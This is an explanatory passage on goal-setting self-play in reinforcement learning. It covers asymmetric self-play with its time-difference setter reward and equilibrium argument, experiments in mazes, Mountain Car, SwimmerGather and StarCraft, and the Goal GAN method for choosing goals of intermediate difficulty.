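# Time-difference and intermediate-difficulty rewards for goal-setting agents in robotics and navigation

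## Goal setters and solvers in robot learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. Goal-setting self-play is a family of these methods in which a learned setter chooses goals and a solver learns to reach them. Much of the work uses simulated robots, such as an arm that moves objects on a table or a four-legged robot that navigates a maze. Researchers hope the setter will supply goals the solver can learn from, so that people don't have to design them.

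A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt of at most T steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and many methods discount it so that later rewards count for less. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input as well as the state, so one network can pursue many goals.

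A goal stands for a set of states, for example every position within distance 0.5 of a chosen point. A sparse reward is 1 when the agent enters that set and 0 before. If the episode ends at the first success, the return is either 1 or 0, so the average return is the probability p that the agent reaches the goal within T steps. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) build their method on this identity in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It is also why so many setter rewards depend only on the solver's success rate.

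### Why sparse rewards stall learning

Sparse rewards are easy to write down. It is simple to check whether a box has arrived at its target, while a formula for "getting closer" takes expertise and often goes wrong. But the learning algorithm needs some successes to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a toy problem. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step until the string matches a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never reach the target. A deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action, solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

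The same paper also describes experiments with a simulated seven-jointed arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and lifting a box to a point in the air. A standard algorithm for continuous control solved none of them from sparse rewards. A bonus for visiting rarely seen states brought some progress on sliding but none on the other two tasks. Rewards based on distance to the target also failed on all three tasks, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that penalties for moving the box the wrong way discouraged exploration.

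Newer algorithms have not solved the problem. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2025) tested several methods that pick no intermediate goals, including curiosity-driven ones, on point mazes, a four-legged robot in a maze, and an arm that moves a cube. All the methods failed even in the easier version of each environment.

Andrychowicz and colleagues got their own arm to learn without a setter. Their method replays a failed attempt as if the state it ended in had been the goal, so a box pushed to the wrong place becomes an example of how to push a box to that place. With this relabelling, the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although half of the lifting episodes started with the box already in the gripper. The bit-flipping agent succeeded with 50 bits. Relabelling changes which goals the solver learns about after an attempt but doesn't determine which goal to attempt next,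 so it can be combined with a setter.

*A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) is harder to reconcile with the view that practice goals are essential. Its agent received no rewards, only a single observation of the finished task, which showed a block in the left-hand bin. It was trained with contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to distinguish states that lie ahead on a trajectory from unrelated ones. Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to pick it up. The paper acknowledges that it has no clear theory of why this works so well.

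### What a maze shows about practice goals

Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to reach any point in a U-shaped maze, starting from one end. If practice goals are drawn uniformly from the area that contains the maze, some land inside walls, where no policy can reach them. Others lie around the bend, where a good policy could reach them but a robot that has only just learned to move forward cannot do so before time runs out. In both cases the return is 0 on every attempt, so it doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones. Goals right beside the start are wasted later in training, because the robot reaches them every time.

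Uniform sampling did very poorly in this maze. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal did not fix this, because the robot learned to stand still to avoid further penalties.

*Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) uses validity and feasibility to distinguish two kinds of hopeless goal. A goal is valid if some policy has a non-zero chance of reaching it. Its feasibility is the probability that the present solver reaches it, so feasibility changes as the solver learns but validity does not. A point inside the wall is invalid, while a point around the bend is valid with a feasibility near zero. Florensa and colleagues use "feasible" for what Racanière and colleagues call "valid".

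Invalid goals become a bigger problem as goals gain dimensions. Florensa and colleagues confined a moving point to a thin strip of a larger space. The strip filled 20 per cent of the space in two dimensions, but they put the reachable share at 0.023 per cent in six. A uniform sampler in six dimensions would therefore draw unreachable goals almost every time.

Training an agent only on the target goals can fail just as badly. In a simulated room built by Racanière and colleagues, the agent had to bring particular pairs of bright colours together at the centre of its view, which sometimes required carrying one object to another. The agent learned nothing when it practised only the target pairs, but it eventually mastered them when a setter chose its goals.

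Uniform sampling works for some problems. Racanière and colleagues mention a Rubik's cube program that trained on cubes scrambled by anywhere from one move to some maximum. All of these goals are valid, many are easy, and learning the easy ones helps with the hard ones. When a problem lacks this structure, the solver needs a curriculum, an order of training goals that changes with the solver's ability.

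### Setting a goal by acting or by naming it

The setter produces the curriculum automatically. It is also called Alice, the teacher, the goal generator or the challenger, and the solver is also called Bob or the student. How the setter expresses a goal matters more than its name.

It can do so by acting. In Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, setter and solver take turns controlling the same body. The setter starts in some state, acts for a while, and then issues a stop action that hands over control. From there the game has two versions:

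- **Reset:** the environment returns to the setter's starting state, and the solver must reach the state where the setter stopped. The solver repeats the setter's task.
- **Reverse:** the solver begins where the setter stopped and must bring the environment back to the setter's starting state. The solver undoes the task.

The reset version needs an environment that can be returned to its starting state, which is easy in a simulator. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, gave the setter and solver separate copies of a simulated table with the objects in the same places. On a real table, someone would have to put the objects back. The reverse version needs an environment where the solver can undo the actions taken. A robot can walk back across a room, but an arm may be unable to retrieve a block it has knocked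 to the floor.

A reverse game can give the solver the wrong practice even when the task can be undone. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up the momentum to climb out. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the reset version there, because coasting down to the start is far easier than climbing, and a reverse game would have had the solver practice coasting instead.

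The choice between the reverse and reset versions can also depend on how self-play episodes begin. In another of their environments, a maze with a light switch and a locked door, the final task always began in the dark. When 30 per cent of self-play episodes began with the light off, the reverse version worked well and the reset version poorly. The setter usually found the light on and could turn it off, so in the reverse version the solver, which had to undo the setter's changes, practised turning it on, as the final task required. When half of the episodes began with the light off, the reset version also gave much faster learning than training on the final task alone.

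A major advantage of setting goals by acting is that the setter shows the goal can be reached. In the reset version, the setter's own trajectory is a solution, and Plappert and colleagues give this as a main reason for choosing the method. The guarantee is weaker in the reverse version, because the solver must return to the starting state and the setter has only shown a way out of it.

A goal setter that acts in the environment can also find goals that random placement would miss. Plappert and colleagues point out that scattering objects uniformly over a table is unlikely to produce a block held in the air by the gripper. But the setter, like the solver, must then learn to control the body. When Florensa and colleagues ran asymmetric self-play for comparison, the setter needed as many attempts as the solver, but their learning curves leave out the setter's attempts.

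A setter can instead name a goal by outputting a point in goal space, such as a pair of coordinates in the maze. This kind of setter doesn't need a body or have to learn to move one. But someone must first define a goal space that a program can sample from, and nothing ensures that a named point is valid. In the colour-finding room, even the designers did not know which colours an agent could produce, because of shadows and the averaging of neighbouring colours.

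These methods therefore rely on states the agent has already reached. Racanière and colleagues train the setter to assign higher probability to goals the solver has reached, regardless of which goal it was attempting. Florensa and colleagues start their generator from states the untrained policy visits. Diaz-Bone and colleagues select only goals the agent has already achieved, which rules out invalid goals, and let the agent act randomly after it reaches a goal so that the set of achieved goals keeps growing.

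### Opposed and aligned rewards

The solver's reward is fairly simple in all of this work. It is higher when the solver reaches the goal, or reaches it sooner. The methods differ in how they reward the setter. The two rewards are opposed if the setter's reward falls when the solver does better on the same goal, and aligned if it rises.

Game theory sorts games by the total paid to the players. In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, in a constant-sum game they add up to a fixed number, and in a general-sum game the total varies. Suppose the solver gets 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for missing it. Four possible rewards for the setter give these results:

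| Setter's reward | Total if the solver succeeds | Total if the solver fails | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a failure | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | constant-sum, opposed |
| −1 for a success | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | zero-sum, opposed |
| 2 for a failure | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | general-sum, opposed |
| 1 for a success | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | general-sum, aligned |

In the top three rows, the setter does best by choosing the goal the solver is most likely to miss, whether the two players' rewards add up to zero, another constant or a varying total. So rewards in a two-player constant-sum game are always opposed, but they can also be opposed when their total varies.

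These ideas are worth keeping apart because self-play's famous successes came in chess and Go, which are zero-sum games between players with the same task. Racanière and colleagues argue that improving opponents provide a natural curriculum where random play wins reasonably often, but that it is less clear how such a contest would train a single agent on a goal that involves no competition. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which concerns programs that write software, makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent challenger has dominant strategies under which the solver learns nothing useful.

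Rewards that set the goal setter against the solver are still common. Plappert and colleagues reward the setter when the solver fails, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues reward it according to how much longer the solver takes than the setter did. The idea has since spread to language models, where *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) presents it as an answer to sparse rewards and traces it to the work of Sukhbaatar, Florensa and their colleagues. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes perhaps the simplest version of opposed rewards, in which one model proposes small programs to run, another answers them, and the proposer maximises the difficulty of its tasks for the current solver.

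Plappert and colleagues point to hierarchical reinforcement learning as an example of aligned rewards. A high-level policy splits a task into subgoals for a low-level policy. The high-level policy's reward comes from the task itself, so it earns more when the low-level policy succeeds.

If nothing else restrains the setter, rewarding it only for the solver's successes lets it choose goals right next to the start, and rewarding it only for the solver's failures lets it choose a point inside a wall. In the reset version, the setter sets goals by acting, so it can't choose a point it is unable to reach. This is a good reason to consider the reward together with how goals are set.

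A setter's reward can also be aligned with the solver's success over one range of ability and opposed to it over another. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* discusses rewards of the form sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, where s is the share of attempts that the solver wins and a and b are positive constants. These rewards are zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and they peak at s = a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, the peak is at s = 0.5, so the setter's reward rises from 0.16 to 0.21 when the solver improves from 0.2 to 0.3 on a goal, and falls from 0.21 to 0.16 when the solver improves from 0.7 to 0.8. Florensa and colleagues' preference for goals the solver reaches some of the time has a similar effect, but favors a band of success rates instead of a single peak.

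### Forerunners

The idea of a machine that invents its own exercises predates these systems. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a search for pairs of a new task and a change to the solver. The search accepts the first pair for which it can verify that the old solver fails the task and the changed solver succeeds without losing any earlier skill. It favours pairs that are quick to find and check. Schmidhuber had earlier built a system for self-made practice in which two modules bet on the outcome of experiments and the winner gained what the loser lost.

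In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013), a robot chooses points in a task space and tries to reach them within a time limit. The system, SAGG-RIAC, divides the space into regions and favours those where the robot's competence has recently risen or fallen most. It sets few goals where the robot always succeeds or keeps missing by the same margin, so the robot gradually discovers the limits of its reach. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call this the closest work to their own. Their method does not need a task space that a program can divide and sample, but it requires an environment that can be reset or reversed.

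## Paying the setter for the solver's extra time

Sukhbaatar and colleagues released asymmetric self-play in 2017 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2018. An agent with a sparse reward needs a great many attempts at a task, and someone has to provide the reward signal for every one. They wanted to reduce the number of these attempts, and they assume that letting the agent move about without such a signal is easy by comparison. Their agent therefore spends some of its episodes on self-play, where all the rewards come from the game between setter and solver, and the rest on the target task, which is the one its designers care about. If the game has already taught the agent to get around, it should need fewer attempts at the target task.

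Only the solver attempts the target task. The setter and solver are separate networks of the same design. The setter receives the current state and the state it started from, while the solver receives the current state and the goal. During the target task, the solver's goal input is set to zero, which lets it distinguish the target task from practice.

The setter's reward must favor goals that are beyond what the solver can already do but still within its reach. Rewarding the setter when the solver fails gives the setter no reason to prefer goals the solver nearly reaches over impossible ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give it a reason by subtracting the setter's own time from its reward.

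### One episode, with numbers

The setter acts for t_A steps, until it issues the stop action or reaches the episode's limit of t_max steps. The solver then acts for t_B steps, until it reaches the goal or the two turns together have used t_max steps. After both turns, each policy receives one reward.

The rewards are

R_B = −γt_B for the solver, and

R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A) for the setter.

Here γ is a constant that scales the game's rewards to about the size of the target task's, not the discount factor it usually denotes in reinforcement learning. If the solver runs out of time, t_B = t_max − t_A, the number of steps remaining after the setter's turn. The reset and reverse games use the same rewards.

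In one of their mazes, Sukhbaatar and colleagues set t_max to 80 and γ to 0.1. Those values give the following rewards:

| Setter stops after | Solver's turn | t_B | Setter's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | reaches the goal in 10 steps | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 steps | reaches the goal in 25 steps | 25 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 steps | times out | 70 | 6 | −7 |
| 30 steps | times out | 50 | 2 | −5 |
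| 40 steps | times out | 40 | 0 | −4 |
| 50 steps | times out | 30 | 0 | −3 |

When the solver times out, the setter's reward is γ·max(0, t_max − 2t_A). Each step the setter takes lowers this reward by 2γ, because it adds one step to the setter's time and takes one from the solver's. With these settings, the reward falls by 0.2 per step and reaches zero at 40 steps.

Among the goals the solver can't yet reach, the setter gets the most reward for choosing the one it can reach itself in the fewest steps. Once the solver learns to reach that goal as fast as the setter did, the reward falls to zero and the setter has to find a slightly harder one. An untrained setter moves more or less at random and doesn't get far, so the first goals are easy. Sukhbaatar and colleagues regard this self-adjusting curriculum as a central contribution of the method.

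If the setter's reward were γt_B, without subtracting t_A, the setter would receive 3.9 for a 39-step walk that the solver repeated in 39 steps, although the solver would have nothing left to learn from it.

"The quickest goal the solver can't reach" is a slight simplification, because the solver's performance varies between attempts and the setter is also rewarded when the solver succeeds slowly. Suppose the solver misses a 10-step goal half the time and otherwise reaches it in 10 steps. The setter's average reward is then 3, the same as for a 25-step goal that the solver always misses. If the solver always reaches the 10-step goal but takes 45 steps, the reward is 3.5. The setter therefore gains from choosing short trips that the solver handles badly, whether or not the solver eventually reaches the goal.

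The reward also depends on the setter's own skill, since t_A is the time the setter took, not the time the goal requires. A setter that takes 30 steps to make a 10-step trip earns 2 instead of 6 when the solver times out, and nothing when the solver reaches the goal within 30 steps. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) suspect that measuring difficulty by time works poorly in the continuous spaces typical of robotics, and they say the setter gets stuck on a fraction of the suitable goals.

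### What an equilibrium would look like

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the reward. They argue that at equilibrium, when neither the setter nor the solver can increase its reward by changing only its own policy, the solver takes the fastest route from any state to any other and the setter's reward is zero.

At equilibrium, the setter earns no reward. If it earned a reward on some goal, the solver would have to be taking longer than the setter did. But a route at least as fast as the setter's exists, so the solver could raise its own reward by switching to the fastest route, and the two would not be at equilibrium.

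Now suppose that, at equilibrium, the solver is slower than it could be between some pair of states. The setter must never set that goal, because if it did, the solver could again earn more by speeding up. But then the setter could earn more by taking the fastest route between the two states and stopping, since the solver would take longer. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so the solver must be as fast as possible between every pair of states.

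Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that this claim rests on strong assumptions. The number of states must be finite, and the policies must be tabular, with a separate entry for every combination of current state and goal. The first step needs this because the solver must be able to speed up on one goal without slowing down on another. A neural network may not be able to do so, since it uses the same weights for all its goals. Transitions must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The starting states must cover the whole space, or the setter might never be able to exploit a slow pair.

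Finally, the game must be either the reset version or a reverse version in a perfectly reversible environment. In the reverse game, if the way back from a goal is longer than the way out, the setter still earns a reward against a perfect solver. The setter may then do best by setting that goal repeatedly, and the solver could be at equilibrium while fast on only a few goals.

The time limit, which the argument omits, also weakens the result. In an 80-step episode, the setter earns nothing from a goal 40 or more steps away, however badly the solver does. The setter therefore has no incentive to expose a slow route to such a goal, so the second step of the argument works only for states less than half the time limit apart.

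Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't show that learning reaches the equilibrium it describes. In the proof, the setter can switch directly to any goal the solver handles badly, but in training it changes its policy in small steps, based on goals it has tried, and gets no signal that a route it never takes would earn it reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues acknowledge that, with small local updates, the solver is sure to be fast only on goals the setter has some chance of setting, and that they can guarantee nothing with neural networks.

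General results on self-play don't guarantee that the time-difference game reaches an equilibrium. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, but in other games the players' strategies can cycle. The guarantee doesn't cover the time-difference game because its two rewards do not add up to a fixed total. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) extends the argument but still assumes equilibrium. It proves that at equilibrium a student driver passes every traffic scenario that has a reasonably realistic solution, because otherwise the teacher could gain by copying that solution.

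Whether the reward helps in practice is therefore a matter for experiments.

### The hallway and the maze

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the method in five environments and averaged the results over ten runs. They trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely when it is followed by a better return than expected.

The simplest environment is a hallway of 25 states, where the agent can step left, step right or stop. In the target task, it starts in one random state and has to stop in another within 30 steps. The policies are tables, as in the equilibrium argument. Self-play is the reverse game, which is effectively the same task, so the researchers don't present this experiment as unsupervised learning. Unlike in the other four environments, they count every training episode.

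The comparison included three alternatives to self-play. An agent trained directly on the target task had few early successes and learned slowly. A second agent learned much faster with a count-based exploration bonus, equal to α/√N for a state it had visited N times. In the third, the setter moved left or right at random until its time ran out. This helped at the very beginning but then held the solver back, because the solver never got to practise long trips. Thirty random steps typically leave a walker only about five states from where it started, while the target task can require a trip of 24. With a trained setter, the goals began easy and grew longer, and the solver did about as well as the count-based agent, for which the researchers had chosen α from eleven values to give the best success rate at 200,000 episodes.

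The second environment is the dark maze, a small grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a locked door. In the target task, the agent must find the light switch (the only thing it can see in the dark), turn on the light, open the door with a key switch, and reach a flag in the other room. The flag is absent during self-play. The solver only has to match what it can see, so if the setter began in the dark, a solver playing the reverse game can ignore the door.

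The log of one training run in this maze is the most direct evidence that the reward produces a curriculum. At first the setter touched no objects before handing over. Then it set goals that involved one object, and as those became less common it moved on to two and then three. Its turns also grew longer. A random setter never touched more than one object in an episode, and solvers trained with it did worse on the target task than those trained with a learned setter.

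In the same maze, the benefit depended greatly on how closely self-play resembled the target task. Whether the reset or the reverse game worked better had depended on how often self-play began in the dark, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. For each setting, they measured how many fewer target-task episodes the agent needed than one trained on the target task alone. The reverse game greatly reduced the number of episodes when the light was usually on at the start, and the reset game did so when it was usually off. In both games, the reduction shrank as the probability moved the other way.

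Their scoring of failed runs makes those bad settings look better than they were. They recorded a speed-up of 1 for any run that never reached the required reward, the same score as for an agent that learned exactly as fast as the baseline, so a setting in which self-play prevented learning would appear to have done no harm.

Making self-play resemble the target task also requires knowing quite a lot about that task in advance. The rewards in the game need no supervision, but choosing the starting conditions and which of the two versions of the game to use may well need some.

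### Two simulated bodies and StarCraft

The next two experiments used continuous physical simulations and compared self-play with two well-known exploration methods. *VIME* (2016) introduced a bonus for experiences that teach the agent more about how the environment responds to its actions. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) introduced SimHash, which extends the counting idea from the hallway. In a continuous space an agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so SimHash assigns each state a short binary code and counts visits to the codes instead. It computes the code by multiplying the state by a random matrix and keeping only the signs of the result. Similar states tend to share a code, and the bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of visits to the code and β sets the size of the bonus.

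In Mountain Car, the agent received a reward of 1 for getting out of the valley and nothing before that. During self-play, the solver succeeded if its position and speed together came within 0.2 of the setter's. REINFORCE trained on the target task alone never solved the problem. With self-play, the agent solved it about as well as VIME and SimHash did.

In SwimmerGather, a harder task, a simulated worm with two joints swims in a thick fluid and earns 1 for each green apple it eats and −1 for each red bomb it touches. Self-play has no apples or bombs, and the solver only has to bring the worm within 0.3 of the right location, in any posture. The worm can therefore learn to swim through self-play, but it has to learn where to go from the target task. The researchers used the reverse version even though the worm's movements aren't strictly reversible.

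REINFORCE alone earned nothing on this task. With self-play, the worm began to earn rewards significantly earlier than with VIME or SimHash, and it ended at about the same level as with SimHash. This is the best result for self-play among the physical simulations, although the setter came to favour one direction and mostly taught the solver to swim that way.

The comparison is imperfect because Sukhbaatar and colleagues adapted the curves for VIME and SimHash from the paper by Tang and colleagues instead of running those methods themselves. Tang and colleagues trained with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The self-play agents chose from a small set of actions for each joint (nine levels for the worm), and the worm repeated each action for 150 simulation frames, compared with 50 in the earlier experiments. Longer repeats may well make it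 easier for a worm to reach places by chance. But Sukhbaatar and colleagues also ran self-play with TRPO on SwimmerGather, and the agent again got rewards sooner, so the choice of learning algorithm probably doesn't explain the advantage.

The last environment is the opening of a game of StarCraft, with no enemies. The agent starts with four workers and a command centre, and gets a reward of 1 for each marine (a soldier) it has trained by the end of 200 steps, or a little over three minutes. It has to mine minerals, save enough to build a barracks, and train marines there. It can also train more workers to speed up the mining. To train more than a few marines, it also needs a supply depot.

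Matching the setter's exact game state would be almost impossible, so the solver succeeds if it has at least as many units of each type, and at least as much mineral, as the setter had. The self-play agent learned much faster than an agent trained with REINFORCE alone, and it ended up performing better than one with a count-based bonus. Self-play and the count-based bonus used the same summary of the game, the numbers of units and the amount of minerals, so a better description of the state doesn't explain self-play's advantage. The self-play agent still outperformed the others when the researchers extended the episode to 300 steps.

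That summary is well suited to the target task because the number of marines is one of its entries. A setter that happens to train a marine gives the solver a goal almost identical to what the designers want. Self-play's success here is unsurprising after the results in the dark maze.

### What the practice cost

In every environment but the hallway, the learning curves count only the episodes or steps spent on the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues call self-play episodes "free" because they use no reward from the environment. They compare this with semi-supervised learning, where researchers usually count only the labelled examples.

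That is reasonable if the reward is the hardest part to obtain, for example if a person has to judge each attempt. It is much less reasonable for a physical robot, where an episode takes the same time and causes the same wear regardless of where the reward comes from. It also biases the comparison with VIME and SimHash, which add their bonuses to ordinary target-task episodes and need no extra episodes.

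How much the accounting matters depends on how much self-play there was, and the sources disagree about that. The paper's list of settings gives the "self-play percentage" as 20 per cent for the maze, 1 per cent for Mountain Car, and 10 per cent for SwimmerGather and StarCraft. But the slides by Sukhbaatar and colleagues describe a mix of 20 per cent target-task episodes and 80 per cent self-play, and the paper reports that 75 per cent of the steps in the TRPO runs on SwimmerGather came from self-play. Plappert and colleagues write that the earlier work did most of its training on target tasks.

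The most likely explanation is that the label in the list of settings is reversed and the figures are the shares of target-task episodes. In that case, the maze agent played four practice episodes for every target-task episode, and the Mountain Car agent played 99. Counting the practice episodes would stretch the maze curve fivefold and the Mountain Car curve a hundredfold, so the Mountain Car agent would do much worse than VIME and SimHash instead of tying with them. If the label is correct, counting the practice episodes would hardly change the curves.

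An independent test leaves the same uncertainty. In *Memory Augmented Self-Play*, Sodhani and Pahuja (2018) reimplemented the method and ran it on small mazes from the same family and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing its free end up to a given height. In the mazes, self-play scored 0.09 to 0.19 points of reward higher than ordinary training at six of the seven checkpoints they list, and slightly lower at the other. After 300,000 episodes, for example, the scores were −3.69 with self-play and −3.86 without. Sodhani and Pahuja take this as confirmation of the original finding, but the effect is small for an average of five runs.

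On Acrobot, the agent trained with self-play reached a higher peak score than the agent trained without it (−612 against −798). But by 50,000 episodes both had fallen to −1,000, the score of an agent that never completes the task.

Sodhani and Pahuja used one batch of self-play for every four batches of the target task in the mazes, and one for every hundred on Acrobot. These ratios match the settings printed in the original paper. If the printed label is wrong, their agents got far less self-play than the original agents, which could explain why they saw so little benefit.

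Sodhani and Pahuja proposed giving the setter a memory by feeding a summary of previous episodes into its network. Without this, the setter has no record of the goals it has already set, so it can waste episodes by setting nearly the same one again. With memory, the average distance between the setter's starting and final states, on a two-dimensional map of the states, rose more than fivefold, and the solver learned faster in the mazes. After 300,000 episodes the solver scored −3.13, improving on plain self-play by much more than plain self-play had improved on training without self-play. On Acrobot, memory raised the peak score to −569 but did not prevent the collapse.

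Sukhbaatar, the original paper's first author, soon dropped the time-difference reward. *Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018) gives the setter a turn of fixed length and the solver a slightly longer one: 5 and 7 steps in a maze, 50 and 70 for a four-legged robot. The solver earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the setter earns 1 when the solver fails. Because every setter's turn is equally long, subtracting the setter's time from its reward would serve no purpose, and the short turn keeps the goals within reach. To let the agent explore further, the method runs several games in a row, each starting where the last one ended.

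The researchers used the original method as a baseline, with almost as many steps of self-play. In a task where the four-legged robot had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, the original method never achieved a positive reward, while the new system averaged 0.5. But the new system also had a high-level policy that gave the solver a new subgoal every 50 steps, and in their maze experiment the researchers credit that hierarchy for the improvement. They didn't compare the two setter rewards with everything else held equal, so the robot's failure with the original method can't be attributed to the time-difference reward.

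## Generating goals the solver reaches some of the time

Florensa and colleagues measure a goal's difficulty directly, by counting how often the solver reaches it, whereas the time-difference reward compares two policies. They train the setter, a network that outputs points in goal space, to produce goals that the current solver reaches on some attempts and misses on others.

Their aim also differs from that of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who used practice goals to prepare an agent for one target task. Florensa and colleagues want a solver that can reach any goal on request. They measure this by coverage, the solver's success rate averaged over a test distribution of goals:

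coverage(π) = E[Rᵍ(π)], with g drawn from the test distribution.

Here π is the solver's policy and Rᵍ(π) is the probability that the solver reaches goal g within the time limit. A solver that always reaches a quarter of the points in a maze and never reaches the others has a coverage of 0.25.

To raise this average, Florensa and colleagues restrict practice to goals of intermediate difficulty, which satisfy

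R_min ≤ Rᵍ(π) ≤ R_max,

with R_min = 0.1 and R_max = 0.9. As the solver improves, different goals fall inside this band, so a curriculum emerges without anyone having to design it. The same group's reverse curriculum generation applies a similar idea to starting states.

### Why goals outside the band teach little

A policy-gradient method needs returns that differ between attempts. With a sparse reward, the variance of the return is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at either edge of the band (p = 0.1 or 0.9), and zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds. At p = 0.001, the solver needs a thousand attempts on average to get one success.

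The upper limit also stops the setter from repeatedly choosing the same few mastered goals. The solver can still gain from those goals by arriving sooner, because Florensa and colleagues train with a discount of 0.998 per step, which makes a success on the last of 500 steps worth about 0.37 of an immediate one. But faster arrival does little for coverage, which depends only on whether the solver arrives in time.

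The argument rests on three assumptions. A solver that has practised enough goals in one area must be able to reach the other goals there. It must also reach nearby goals occasionally, or the band could not spread. And if any policy can reach a goal, some policy must reach it reliably. Otherwise, a goal that even the best policy reaches only half the time would stay in the band forever, and the solver would keep practising it after it could no longer improve.

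### How Goal GAN learns to name goals

Nobody can test the solver on every point in a continuous goal space, so Florensa and colleagues train a generator to produce goals in the band. Their method, Goal GAN, adapts the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks best known for producing images. Each iteration has six steps:

1. The generator G turns random noise vectors z into goals. These make up two thirds of the batch. The other third comes from a store of earlier goals, so that the solver doesn't forget how to reach them.
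2. The solver practises on the batch and updates its policy. Florensa and colleagues use TRPO, but any reinforcement learning algorithm would do.
3. The method labels each goal y = 1 if the solver's success rate on it fell within the band, and y = 0 if not.
4. The discriminator D learns to give high scores to goals with label 1, and low scores both to goals with label 0 and to the generator's own output.
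5. The generator adjusts its output according to the discriminator's scores.
6. The store takes in the new goals, except any that lie too close to a goal it already holds.

The discriminator minimises a sum of three squared errors:

V(D) = E_g[ y·(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)·(D(g) + 1)² ] + E_z[ (D(G(z)) + 1)² ].

The first average runs over the goals from the previous iteration, and the second over random noise vectors. The term with y pulls the scores of goals in the band towards 1. The term with 1 − y pulls the scores of goals that were too easy or too hard towards −1, and the last term does the same for new goals from the generator. The ordinary least-squares version of this network has no term for labelled counterexamples. Florensa and colleagues added one because the generator has few good examples to learn from.

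The generator minimises V(G) = E_z[ D(G(z))² ], which pushes the discriminator's scores for its goals toward 0. If the generator produces goals in a corridor exactly as often as goals in the band occur there, the discriminator's loss pulls the corridor's score equally toward 1 and −1. The score settles at 0, and the generator's loss no longer pushes it to change. In an area with no goals in the band, every term in the discriminator's loss pulls the score toward −1, and the generator moves elsewhere.

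"Adversarial" describes this contest between the generator and the discriminator, neither of which controls the robot. The generator is not rewarded for the solver's success or failure. A goal that the solver always misses gets the same label as one it always reaches.

Florensa and colleagues also add random noise to each coordinate of a generated goal, with a standard deviation of 1 in an arena 10 metres across. The noise moves some goals past the area the solver already knows, so part of the outward spread comes from it rather than from what the generator has learned.

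### What four attempts can show

The labels come from attempts the solver has already made in training, so they cost nothing extra, but there are few of them: at most four for most goals. With four attempts, the possible results are:

| Successes | Estimated success rate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | too hard |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | in the band |
| 2 of 4 | 0.5 | in the band |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | in the band |
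| 4 of 4 | 1 | mastered |

Moving R_min from 0.1 to 0.2, or R_max from 0.9 to 0.8, changes none of these labels. Florensa and colleagues therefore describe the method as almost unaffected by the choice of R_min between 0 and 0.25 or R_max between 0.75 and 1. This robustness comes from the coarse measurement, so it doesn't show that goals with a success rate of 0.05 are as useful as those with a rate of 0.2.

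Four attempts also blur the edges of the band. A goal with true success rate p gets the label "in the band" unless all four attempts turn out the same way, which gives a probability of 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴:

| True success rate | Chance of the label "in the band" |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 4% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 34% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 88% |

In practice, the method is more likely to select goals whose success rate p is near one half. The chance of selection rises with p(1 − p), known as learnability in later work.

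The labels are also slightly out of date, because the solver's policy changes during the attempts used to compute them. Florensa and colleagues tested how much this matters by relabeling each goal from three new attempts with the updated policy. The more accurate labels sped up learning only slightly.

### Results on the ant and the point mass

The main experiments use the simulated four-legged robot, known as the Ant, in open space and in the U-shaped maze. The robot has 500 steps to bring its centre within 0.5 metres of the goal. Florensa and colleagues compared Goal GAN with four baselines and averaged the results over ten runs:

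- uniform sampling of goals
- uniform sampling with a penalty for distance from the goal
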